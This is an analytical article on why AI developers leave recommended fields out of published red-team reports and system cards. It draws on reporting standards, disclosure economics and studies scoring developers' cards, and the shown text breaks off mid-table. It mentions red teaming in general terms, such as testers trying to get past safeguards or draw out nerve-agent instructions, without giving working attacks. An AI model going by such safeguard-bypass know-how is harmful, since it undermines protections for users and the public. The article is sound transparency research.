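# Why AI developers leave recommended information out of red-team reports

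## What red-team reports are asked to contain, and seven explanations for what is missing

Red teaming is the deliberate attempt to make an AI system behave harmfully or to get past its safeguards, in order to find weaknesses. A tester might spend an afternoon trying to coax a chatbot into giving instructions for a nerve agent, or use a second model to write thousands of hostile prompts. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do some of this work before they release a model. They publish an account of it in a system card, a public report issued with the model that covers its tests, risks and safeguards. Standards bodies and researchers have listed what such an account should include, and the published accounts often lack many of the listed items. It is harder to establish why, because readers can't see the decisions behind the omissions.

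The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union against a "blue team", and computer security specialists later adopted it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces this history and compares six exercises on AI systems, including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The exercises had little in common. Some developers brought in hand-picked experts in national security or medicine, set no fixed time limit and sometimes gave them a version of the model without its safeguards. Others hired crowd workers for a fixed number of minutes or tasks and let them use only the ordinary interface. In a few cases, language models carried out the attacks. The US government's definition, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", covers all of these.

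Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time tended to return to whichever kind of harm was easiest to provoke, so harder attacks may have gone untried. The details of the testing therefore matter, because a statement that "external testers found no serious problems" is much weaker evidence after an hour of crowd work than after six weeks of expert work.

System cards are a loose category too. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications policy agency, distinguishes a model card, which describes a single model's performance and intended uses, from a system card, which describes how several models work together in a product. Developers now use both names, and "model report", for much the same document. Many cite a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues as their template, but NTIA found that the results varied widely in breadth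 and depth.

### The STREAM standard

A recommended field is an item of information that a standard or guidance document recommends including in a report, such as the number of test runs. An omission is the absence of such a field, whatever the cause. The term does not imply that a developer broke a rule. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most AI risk management as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law.

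*STREAM (ChemBio): A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports*, published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, sets out an unusually detailed list of recommended fields. The group included staff of METR and SecureBio, which evaluate AI models for dangerous capabilities, and of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. They started from a checklist that one of them, Luca Righetti, had made for reading companies' reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. Three lead authors expanded the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and took comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

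The result has 28 criteria in six categories. For each criterion, a report earns one point for satisfying it, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. One field from each category shows the level of detail.

| Category | Example of a field | Minimum | Needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What a score would prove | Whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability | The score ranges that would count, the reason for them, and whether the testers fixed them before the test |
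| Test construction, grading and scoring | Number of test items | How many separate items the model faced | If these came from a longer test, its length and the method of selection |
| Model elicitation | Safeguards during testing | Which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to bypass them | How hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they did not try |
| Model performance | Statistical uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of test runs behind the figures |
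| Baseline performance | Human comparison group | How many people took the test, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Results interpretation | Time to think before release | Some statement of how long the safety team had with the results | A rough figure, such as a number of days |

The third category is elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning and computing power that testers use to draw out what a model can do. If a model performs poorly when testers make little effort, that is weak evidence of what it could do for a user who tries harder.

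No test has to meet all 28 criteria. Some apply only when humans grade the answers, some only when a program does, and others depend on whether the test has a human comparison group. Between 19 and 23 would normally apply to a given test.

Several design choices affect how to interpret a missing field. McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the model report, so a developer who published the human baseline in an earlier paper gets no credit for it. They grade the reporting, not the test, so a badly designed evaluation can get full marks if the report describes it in enough detail for a reader to spot the flaws. They also tried to keep the reporting burden low, and after writing sample answers they concluded that a few sentences would satisfy many of the criteria.

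McCaslin and colleagues dropped or adapted criteria that biosecurity experts and people familiar with the companies' testing had flagged as risky to answer in public. For the remaining criteria, they allow attestation, a public statement by an independent party that has seen the withheld material and vouches for some claim about it. A developer can therefore withhold a dangerous detail and still get credit for it, as long as a body such as a government AI safety institute has received the detail and the model report includes that body's statement.

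McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM v1 for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, which use set lists of questions or tasks with a scoring method. They expect many of its requirements to matter for red teaming too, but warn that the list is not sufficient for it and that some criteria may be unnecessary or need changing. The requirements to report the model version, active safeguards, elicitation effort and time for interpretation carry over almost unchanged. Reporting the number of test items doesn't suit red teaming, because an expert who improvises attacks for forty hours has no fixed list of items, and a human baseline makes little sense when the question is whether a safeguard breaks. STREAM can therefore guide red-team reporting, but a low score against it is only indirect evidence about how well a developer describes its red teaming.

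### Fields specific to red teaming

The closest thing to an official list is in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For each red-team exercise, the Institute suggests that developers document the risks under study, the goal they gave the team, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, time and level of access it had. They should also summarize the results, including how far the team succeeded and what it thinks the outcome means. The Institute also suggests that developers list their safeguards and the evidence that these work. If they add safeguards because of what the testers found, they should consider repeating the red-teaming.

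Feffer and colleagues cover similar topics in a list of questions for anyone planning an exercise. They ask for more detail about people and money, including how many testers came from inside the company, what incentives they had, and what the exercise cost. They also ask for more detail about repairs, including who is responsible for each fix and how anyone will check that it worked. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) also treats repair as part of red teaming. The last five of its fifteen steps are an analysis of the results, two reports, an improvement plan, and a follow-up.

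Together, these sources recommend that red-team reports state who tested the model, for how long, with what access and with which safeguards switched on, what the testers found, and what the developer then fixed.

These documents are written for different readers, though. The U.S. AI Safety Institute intends its documentation lists for both internal records and external sharing, and acknowledges that some details may be suitable only for national security authorities. It recommends that the public transparency report describe methods in as much detail as possible without endangering public safety, and safeguards in as much detail as possible without making them ineffective. The Japanese guide is written for managers and executives inside the company. In the European Union, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers submit a Safety and Security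 Model Report before release that covers mitigations and external evaluations, but submitting the report is not the same as publishing it. A developer may therefore have recorded information, and even shown it to someone, without including it in the system card.

Developers differ widely in what they publish. Three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined led to the release of specific examples of harmful behaviour. One release included a full dataset of 38,961 attacks, and the other two included only a selection. Developers withheld the specifics as too sensitive when the exercise concerned national security or a model already in public use.

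### Three routes to a missing field

A field can be missing from a report because nobody measured it. If no one logged the testers' hours, the company cannot report them even if it wants to. A field can also be missing because someone measured it but nobody wrote it up. The person who drafted the system card may not have asked for the figure, or may not have thought it worth including. Or the figure may have been in a draft until a lawyer, a security reviewer or an executive took it out. Removing it before publication is a redaction, even if the published text shows no sign of the removal.

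Readers mostly can't tell these explanations apart from the report alone. NTIA complained in 2024 that the variety of formats made it difficult to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns", and gave an example from training data. Meta's model card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one web collection and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. The card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Meta almost certainly knew what it had trained its own model on, so the gap was not a failure to measure. But an outsider cannot know whether an earlier draft of the card contained the breakdown. Gaps in red-team reports are even harder to explain, because many of the recommended fields, such as hours spent or the share of attacks that succeeded, can be filled in only if someone decided in advance to count.

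Some recommended fields would help readers tell these explanations apart. McCaslin and colleagues give at least partial credit to a developer who states plainly that a comparison was not done, and full credit if the developer explains why. They also accept a sample test question with its dangerous parts blacked out, which at least lets readers see that the text exists. Feffer and colleagues ask, in their question bank, that anyone who withholds or delays details justify doing so. A system card that gave this justification for every withheld or delayed detail would remove most of the guesswork about why it was missing.

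### Seven explanations

Without such answers, people who discuss the gaps have offered seven explanations.

- Competitive secrecy. Rivals read system cards, and a developer that describes its testing methods or its model's weaknesses may hand them something of commercial value. Economists call the resulting loss a proprietary cost.
- Legal liability. A written record that a company knew of a danger before release could help a plaintiff or a regulator later, so the company has a reason to write less.
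- Information hazards, meaning the risk that true information, once published, helps someone cause harm. Lee (2024), in *No Safety Without Standards*, a commentary on disclosure rules for red teaming, points out that a description of how testers broke a model may serve as a blueprint for others.
- Confidentiality agreements. Outside testers often work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that limits what they may reveal, and details that only they could supply then stay out of public view.
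- The lack of a standard format. Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure or requirement for reporting red-team results. Writers who have no template decide for themselves what belongs in a report, and may leave things out without meaning to.
- Release schedules. McCaslin and colleagues describe model reports as the product of aggressive commercial timetables, with in-house teams and outside evaluators under intense time pressure. There may be too few days to run the extra test or to write it up.
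- Reputational cost. A careful record of failures gives journalists and critics material that a vaguer report would not, and the developer that documents most may look the least safe.

These explanations can all be true at once, partly because they apply to different stages of the work. A tight schedule can stop a measurement from being made, the lack of a template can keep a finished measurement out of the draft, and worries about lawsuits or misuse can lead a reviewer to cut it afterwards. A single system card may have gaps from all of these causes.

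Several explanations can also apply to the same omission. Suppose a contractor who has signed an NDA breaks a model's biological safeguards in 30 of 100 attempts. The security staff worry that the method will spread, the lawyers and communications staff dislike the number, and there is little time before launch. Any of these would be enough to keep the figure out, so removing one might change nothing. If the company waived its NDA and the figure still did not appear, it would not follow that the NDA had never mattered.

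Some of these explanations contribute to others. A company's fear of its competitors may lead it to write a strict NDA, so that secrecy is the motive for the confidentiality terms. Where no set format exists, few readers notice an omission, which makes it easier to leave information out for any of the other six reasons. A developer that truthfully gives one reason in public may also have had others.

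## What the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a seller will volunteer information that buyers lack and no law requires the seller to disclose, and what buyers should conclude from silence. Their models concern apples, diamonds and company shares, so they apply to red teaming only by analogy. They are still useful because they give definite predictions about which results developers will leave out and what would lead them to publish those results, whereas a motive such as fear of bad press could explain almost any omission from a system card.

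### Why silence should not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but may not lie. If he stays silent, buyers should assume the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, they should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and does best to state the true number.

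The same argument works for test results. Suppose many developers each run one red-team test, and results are spread evenly from 0 (the safeguards fail completely) to 1 (they hold against everything). Each developer wants readers to think its result is as high as possible. Readers who knew nothing about the silent developers would guess 0.5 for each, so every developer above 0.5 gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5, so readers lower their guess to 0.25, and everyone above 0.25 now gains by publishing. The guess falls to 0.125, then lower still, until only a developer with a result of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this process unraveling.

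Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. The buyer, with what Milgrom called "extreme skepticism", assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

The seller in these models discloses because he cares only about how good his product looks. A developer's fear of looking bad therefore can't by itself explain why recommended information stays out of its reports. Something must also stop readers from assuming the worst about what is missing, or publication must harm the developer in some other way.

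Grossman's argument holds only if the seller has the information, buyers know that he has it, and he can state it at no cost in a form that an outsider can check. Grossman gives cases where these conditions fail. A doctor can easily tell a patient which medical school he attended, but to explain his research on ulcers he might have to teach the patient four years of medicine. He could say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody can verify that. Nor can anyone verify a system card's mention of "extensive testing by experts". "Eleven testers, 400 hours" is easier to check, provided that someone outside the company can see the records.

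Milgrom acknowledges another condition, that the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also works out a version in which the buyer can take in only some of the facts, say six out of thirty. The salesman then reports the six most favorable, and the buyer assumes that the other twenty-four are no better than the worst of those six. Readers of a system card that describes a handful of tests could reason the same way, but only if they knew how many others the developer had run.

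### When publishing has a cost

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure costs the firm something. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia 2001) sets out a later version, in which a company knows how strong demand for its product will be next season. Investors would value the company more highly if they knew that demand was strong, but rivals could use the same news to plan their own production. The company therefore publishes only news good enough to outweigh the harm from rivals. Verrecchia shows that the news must be better when disclosure costs more, and that the company discloses everything when disclosure costs nothing.

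Suppose publishing red-team results harms each developer by a fixed amount c, equivalent to a drop of c in readers' opinion, measured on the same scale as the results. Suppose also that developers with results below some threshold t stay silent. Their results are spread evenly between 0 and t, so readers value silence at the midpoint, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. These must be equal, because otherwise that developer would clearly prefer one option and the threshold would lie somewhere else. Setting t − c = t/2 gives t = 2c.

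When c is 0.1, developers publish only results above 0.2, and a fifth of them publish nothing. When c is 0.3, the threshold is 0.6. Once c reaches 0.5, no developer publishes.

In this model, readers would be wrong to treat every gap as proof of a disastrous result. When c is 0.3, a developer with a fairly good result of 0.55 withholds it and accepts a valuation of 0.3, because publishing would leave it with only 0.25.

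The cost of disclosure can vary by item. Publishing a list of successful attack prompts might be very costly, while publishing the number of hours that testers worked might cost almost nothing. The STREAM standard asks for many items like the second, and under the cost model developers have little reason to omit them unless rivals or lawyers could use them against the developer.

Verrecchia also reports findings that complicate the competitive-secrecy explanation. Disclosure may become less costly with time, so a firm may later publish what it first withheld. Economists also disagree about the effect of competition. Some who modelled a firm deciding whether to enter a market found that more competition encourages disclosure, while others who modelled firms already in the market found the opposite. Evidence that developers with many close rivals publish less would fit the secrecy explanation,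 but the theory doesn't strictly require it.

Firms may also do better if they settle on a policy before they see the facts. In one of Verrecchia's examples, a company that decides after it learns about demand ends up disclosing everything, though it would have preferred a prior rule of saying nothing. The timing of the decision also affects what readers can infer from gaps in system cards. A developer that decides case by case will leave things out mainly when the results are bad, whereas one that decided years ago never to describe its elicitation methods will leave them out whatever its latest results are.

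### When readers cannot tell whether anyone ran the test

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not change the company's earnings. An earnings forecast, for example, may move the share price without affecting future earnings. Dye, and later Jung and Kwon (1988) in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, explored one answer, which is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Silence is then a weaker sign of bad news, so managers who have bad news can withhold it without being identified.

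For red teaming, let p be the probability that a given developer ran the test, as readers see it. Publishing now costs nothing. Some silent developers never ran the test. They make up a share 1 − p of all developers, and readers can only value them at the general average of 0.5. The other silent developers ran it and got a result below the threshold t. They make up a share p × t, and their results average t/2. Readers can't separate these groups, so they value silence at the weighted average of the two. A developer exactly at the threshold gets t if it publishes, so the weighted average must also equal t:

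[(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t] = t

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p))/p, which is about 0.41 when p is 0.5 and about 0.24 when p is 0.9.

The first figure can be checked with an example of 100 developers, 50 of whom ran the test. About 21 of those 50 have results below 0.41 and withhold them. Their results average 0.21, and the 50 developers who didn't run the test would average 0.5. Together, these 71 developers average 0.41, so a developer with exactly that result gains nothing by disclosing it.

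Verrecchia's survey contains a simpler variant in which silence doesn't change readers' estimate of p, the probability that the developer has a result. At p = 0.5, this lowers the threshold to 0.33. The fuller calculation is better because silence should lower that estimate.

| Obstacle to unraveling | Threshold for publishing | Share of all developers that publish | Share of silent developers that hold a result |
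|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0.1 | 0.20 | 80% | 100% |
| Cost of 0.3 | 0.60 | 40% | 100% |
| Readers think half ran the test | 0.41 | 29% | 29% |
| Readers think nine in ten ran it | 0.24 | 68% | 68% |

As testing becomes more common, developers publish more, but those that stay silent are more likely to be hiding a result. When half of developers have tested (p = 0.5), most of the silent ones have nothing to report, but when 90% have tested (p = 0.9), about two-thirds of the silent ones are hiding a result.

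Verrecchia points out that outsiders probably can't observe a firm's threshold but may be able to observe how often firms disclose. For AI developers, this means counting how many system cards include each field. The count would not show why some developers leave a field out. If 68% of developers published a field, the omissions could be explained by doubt about whether the others ran the test, as in the last row of the table, or by a publishing cost of about 0.16 with no such doubt. The two explanations predict different results when developers have to state whether they ran the test. That statement removes the doubt, so developers can no longer rely on it to withhold the field, but a publishing cost would still lead some of them to do so. This is one reason to value the partial credit STREAM gives a developer for saying plainly that it made no comparison.

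The theory also covers timing. According to Jung and Kwon, a manager who has been withholding information may disclose it after investors learn bad news from another source, to show that matters are less bad than they fear. On the scale used here, a developer with a result of 0.25 stays silent when p is 0.5, because the threshold is 0.41. If an outside researcher then shows convincingly that its safeguards deserve no more than 0.3, the range of possible results shrinks to between 0 and 0.3, and the threshold falls in proportion, to about 0.12. The developer now gains by publishing its 0.25, which also reveals that it had the figure all along.

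Delay alone is weaker evidence of concealment. *Not Only What but also When* presents a model in which investors interpret later disclosures more favorably than earlier ones. In it, managers are more likely to disclose early if they care more about the short-term share price, for instance because they are about to issue shares or debt. If this applies to AI developers, a developer about to raise money would have an extra reason to publish good test results quickly.

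### How people respond to silence in the laboratory

All these calculations assume that readers reason correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption with a simple game. A sender with private information could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. Participants were promised cash payments that depended partly on their own decisions, partly on other people's and partly on chance. The researchers also recorded the players' beliefs so that they could compare what people did with what they expected.

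The senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so the game did not unravel completely. How much a sender withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Senders who stayed silent took advantage of receivers, many of whom were too trusting and, without repeated feedback, did not treat silence as a bad enough sign.

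A small extension of the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that publishing costs nothing and everyone knows that the developer ran the test, but a fraction n of readers naively value silence at 0.5, while the rest correctly value it at t/2. If the developer cares about the average opinion, the threshold t becomes n/(1 + n). The developer then withholds results below about 0.17 if one reader in five is naive, and below about 0.33 if half are.

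The players in the laboratory differ from the readers of system cards, some of whom are specialists who know what a thorough report looks like. These specialists may notice a missing figure that the general public would overlook. But they seldom learn later what the figure was, so they lack the repeated feedback that might teach them how harshly to judge its absence. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure argues that policymakers should help customers understand silence. A published list of the fields expected in a red-team report might give readers some of that help.

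### What each explanation predicts

Competitive secrecy, legal liability and information hazards all fit the cost model. The developer itself bears the costs of the first two. Information hazards mostly harm other people, so they discourage publication only if the developer cares about those people or expects to be blamed.

Tight schedules and missing templates fit the model of uncertain readers better. They lead some developers to leave out information without meaning to conceal it, which can make it harder to spot a developer that deliberately omits a bad result. An NDA can provide similar cover if readers can't tell whether it forbids publication or the developer would rather not publish.

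Worries about reputation and worries about liability would often lead a developer to omit the same information, such as a high rate of successful attacks. Confidential reports to a regulator would help to separate these motives, because they do little harm to a company's public image but can still create legal trouble. A developer worried only about reputation should therefore be willing to submit one. A developer worried about liability should change what it discloses in response to new lawsuits and changes in the law, even when press coverage stays the same.

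It is also uncertain whether liability would lead a developer to publish more or less. Verrecchia notes that a manager may volunteer bad news to reduce the company's liability for having withheld it. Similarly, a developer that fears being sued for failing to warn its users might publish more about known failures, while one that fears its own records could be used against it might publish less. The table gives the second prediction because only that one could explain an omission.

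Developers would leave out elicitation methods whether they were protecting trade secrets or trying to prevent misuse. A developer worried only about misuse should be willing to share the methods in confidence with a competitor's safety team, but one guarding a commercial advantage would refuse. Tight schedules and the lack of a reporting format would both leave gaps that have little to do with whether the results were good. Giving developers a template but no extra time would help separate these two causes. They should then fill in the fields that take a sentence but still omit those that need another week of testing.

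A legal duty to publish could make developers include the missing fields under almost any of the seven explanations, so its effect would reveal little about why they had left them out. Narrower changes, such as a waived NDA or a new template, are more informative. The predictions below are inferences from the models and from the explanations themselves, and each assumes that its explanation is the only reason for the omissions.

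| Explanation | Which fields should be missing | From which developers | When | What should bring them back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive secrecy | Elicitation methods, tools and costs, whether results are good or bad | Those whose methods would be useful to close rivals | Mainly around launch, and less as the methods age | Rivals publish the same details, or the methods lose their commercial value |
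| Legal liability | Serious failures that the company knew about before release, especially unrepaired ones | Those most exposed to lawsuits or regulators | When a lawsuit or investigation is under way or likely | Legal protection for published findings, or greater liability for silence |
| Information hazards | Working attacks and details of dangerous tasks, while staffing, hours and overall totals remain | Those whose models could give the most help to an attacker | Until a repair makes the attack useless, or indefinitely for dangerous knowledge | A repair, or attestation by a body that has seen the details |
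| Confidentiality agreements | Outside testers' methods and findings, while comparable in-house details remain | Those that hire outside testers under strict contracts | While the contract's restrictions last | A waiver, or a contract that allows publication |
| No standard format | Cheap and harmless details, with different ones missing from each card | Any developer, especially one with little reporting experience | Until developers adopt a common template | A template, even without more time or any legal duty |
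| Release schedules | Slow items such as repeated runs, human comparison groups and retests after repairs | Those hurrying to match a rival's launch | At rushed releases, with some gaps closing in later updates | A later launch date or an updated card |
| Reputational cost | Attack success rates and other unflattering results, while flattering ones remain | Those with weak results whose readers do not penalize silence | Whenever results are poor, until outsiders report something worse | Readers who treat gaps as bad news, or an outside report that makes silence look worse than the truth |

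## Which details are missing, and from whose reports

Each of the seven explanations predicts a different pattern of gaps, so one way to test them is to count which fields are missing from published reports. Several research groups have done this since 2025, but most studied benchmark tests or transparency in general, and only some of their findings apply to red teaming.

### Three system cards from spring 2025

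Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's card for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped to write the standard. They chose companies that had publicly committed to testing for chemical and biological risks and whose cards described those tests in enough detail to compare. Some other companies had published no card for their leading model, or one with too little detail. The results therefore describe some of the most detailed reporting of the time, and the typical card probably had more gaps.

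For most tests, two of the three researchers scored every criterion separately and wrote down their reasons, but only one did the first scoring of the Gemini card. All three then met to settle disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote, and sent the scores to the companies' safety teams for comment. They did not score red teaming, which the first version of STREAM does not cover.

Reed and colleagues give their overall result out of 23 criteria rather than STREAM's full 28, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives to each other. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly by at least one card, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No card met the other seven, even in part. The total of 16 combines the best treatment of each criterion across every test in all three cards, so it makes the reporting look more complete than it was for any one test. OpenAI met 11 of 20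 applicable criteria, at least in part, for a test of laboratory protocols called ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

OpenAI's two scores differ even though the company published both in the same card. Information hazards may explain some of the difference, since the long-form questions seem to deal more directly with biological threats. But many of the missing items were harmless. Reed and colleagues note that a developer could often fill a gap by copying the number of questions or the human scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

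### One test in three cards

The clearest evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to measure whether a model can troubleshoot problems in laboratory protocols. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all ran a version of it. Google gave confidence intervals for its model's score but no human scores to compare it with, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

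It is hard to explain the omission of human scores or confidence intervals as a precaution against misuse. A human score is the share of questions that experts got right, which can't help anyone grow a virus, and OpenAI and Anthropic evidently thought it safe to publish. A confidence interval is even more harmless, since it only describes how far a score might have moved by chance.

Competitive secrecy doesn't explain the missing margin of error either. The human scores came from SecureBio's own work, so Google had no secret to protect. Anyone who knows a score and the number of questions can also work out a rough margin, so a rival would learn nothing from seeing it in print. If a model got 59% on a test of 100 questions, the usual formula gives 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points either way. This calculation takes a few minutes, so a tight schedule could explain the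 omission only if the writers were too rushed to think of it.

Concern for its reputation is a more plausible reason for Google's omission of human scores. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, and that comparison showed steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to Google's results on six tests, Gemini did better than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. That looks worse for a model that might help someone make a weapon. Google may also have thought the comparison unfair, because the human experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to pick out every correct answer, while Google had used a version with a single correct answer. But OpenAI had also used the easier format and still gave a human score.

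The lack of a standard format fits the whole pattern best, since the missing details would have been easy and harmless to report and differed from card to card. This evidence covers only one benchmark in three cards, and it can't rule out a reputational motive at Google. But it does show that hazards and secrecy, two of the most common explanations, are poor ones for at least some of the gaps.

The same test also shows how much a small omission can matter. OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% in the single-answer format, which suggests that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had named the format it used but had not explained how the choice might affect the result. It could not have compared its method with the one SecureBio recommends, because SecureBio published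 its recommendation after the card came out. OpenAI did clearly explain its change to ProtocolQA, which it had converted from a multiple-choice test to an open-ended one.

### Fields missing from all three cards

If one card includes a field that another omits, a developer can clearly publish it, but we can't infer this for the seven criteria that nobody met. Reed and colleagues single out example questions, full elicitation details, and what results would have changed the company's conclusion.

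Information hazards are a plausible reason to withhold example questions. Anthropic's card described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", and the company would understandably not want to print one. Developers may also worry that future models will train on a published question, which would spoil the test. However, in a 2024 study of biological threats, OpenAI had published questions with the sensitive parts removed, and a single example reveals little of a test. Hazards are therefore a weaker reason for withholding a redacted question than for withholding a whole one.

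Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details for fear of helping attackers or giving away something of commercial value. Both guesses are reasonable, and nothing in the cards favours one over the other. They probably apply more strongly to red teaming, because a description of how a tester got past a model's safeguards could work against a product already in use, while a good prompting method for a multiple-choice test is of limited use to a criminal.

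In the third field, the missing detail is a decision rule. OpenAI internally sets "indicative thresholds", results that would suggest a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not state how the results would combine into an overall judgment. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole while the science is new. A less charitable reading is that companies don't want critics, regulators or a court to be able to point out that they broke a published rule. The same worry could arise in red teaming, where a developer would have to state in advance how many successful attacks it would tolerate before delaying a release.

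Reed and colleagues also say that developers may not have thought of some of these fields. STREAM did not exist when the three cards came out. The comparison is now more than a year old, and the researchers' impression was that reporting had been getting more detailed.

### Which companies report on risk

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered more companies in less detail. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to the terms of use. Twelve disclosed tests of what their models could do, but only four both tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

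The table shows how the companies did on the indicators closest to red teaming. The last column counts five indicators: a list of the risks considered, the risk tests themselves, enough code and prompts to repeat them, the outside bodies that tested the model before release, and the parties contracted to assess risk.

| Company | Published risk tests at release | Named contracted risk evaluators | Reported how well safeguards worked | Risk indicators met, out of 5 |
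|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes | No | 3 |
| Amazon | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Writer | No | No | No | 2 |
| DeepSeek, Google, Meta | No | No | No | 1 each |
| Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | No | No | No | 0 each |

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the product, and hold back risk results because these could increase liability and invite lawsuits. The liability explanation is a conjecture, and the numbers do not test it. A company that feared bad headlines or helping attackers would leave the same gap. The gap could also arise without anyone wanting to hide anything, since marketing staff have a strong reason to ask for benchmark scores before a launch, and perhaps nobody with similar influence asks for the red-team results.

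A company that ran tests can still get a "no" in the first column, because the indicator counts only results published at release. Google gets a "no" although its June 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contained the chemical and biological results that Reed and colleagues examined.

Competitive secrecy does not explain this ranking well. OpenAI and Anthropic compete closely, and their testing methods should be among the most valuable to rivals, yet they disclosed more about risk than Mistral or Midjourney. Secrecy better explains the index's scores on data, computing power and other inputs, where OpenAI and Anthropic each met at most 3 of the 34 indicators. A company may keep how it builds a model secret and still be fairly open about how it tests it.

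IBM's perfect score also needs careful interpretation. For the risk indicator, IBM listed scores in seven categories from a test framework called ATTAQ, such as 0.85 for explicit content and 0.81 for leaks of personal information. These figures are useful, but publishing them poses little danger, so they do not show that a developer could be equally open about an expert's attempts to get help with a nerve agent from a much more capable model.

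IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which had the three highest overall scores, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the model's risks when they build it into their own products. If so, other developers may leave out details because their readers don't insist on them. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses, and its overall score was only 39 out of 100.

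### How much depends on effort

Seven of the 13 companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. The reports that companies prepared scored about twice as high on average, and Wan and colleagues conclude that a good part of a company's score depends on the effort it puts in. Companies had at least four weeks to prepare a report. After the first round of scoring, all 13 could correct or add to the record, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

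This is some evidence for the less sinister explanations. If a company can supply a missing detail when asked to fill in a form by a deadline, it probably had no overriding reason to keep that detail secret.

However, the companies that prepared their own reports were already somewhat more open than the others. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend on public material, such as model weights or terms of use, which the researchers could have found themselves. Companies that prepared their own reports met 4.6 of these indicators on average, compared with 3.5 for the others.

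The effort of preparing a report also seems to matter least for red teaming. Only company-prepared reports scored any points on 59% of the indicators about data and computing power, compared with 17% of those about the model itself, which include the risk tests. Anthropic was one of four companies that published risk tests at release, though it didn't prepare a report. Amazon, Google, Meta and Writer all prepared reports but missed that indicator, since a report prepared a few months later can't change what a company published at release.

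### Who tested, and with what access

The recommended fields for red teaming include the testers' identity, their time and their access to the model. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of context in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, 13 from developers and seven from outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute. They counted red teaming as a kind of evaluation, which makes their findings more relevant here than the STREAM comparison. They scored each feature 0 if a report left it out, 1 if the report covered it minimally and 2 if the report covered it fully.

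They also checked 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and companies' own safety policies, to see which features evaluators should report under each one. This table shows the two sets of scores side by side.

| Feature | Average score in 20 reports, out of 2 | Frameworks that ask for it, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluation covered | 1.25 | 15 |
| How the evaluators did it | 1.15 | 13 |
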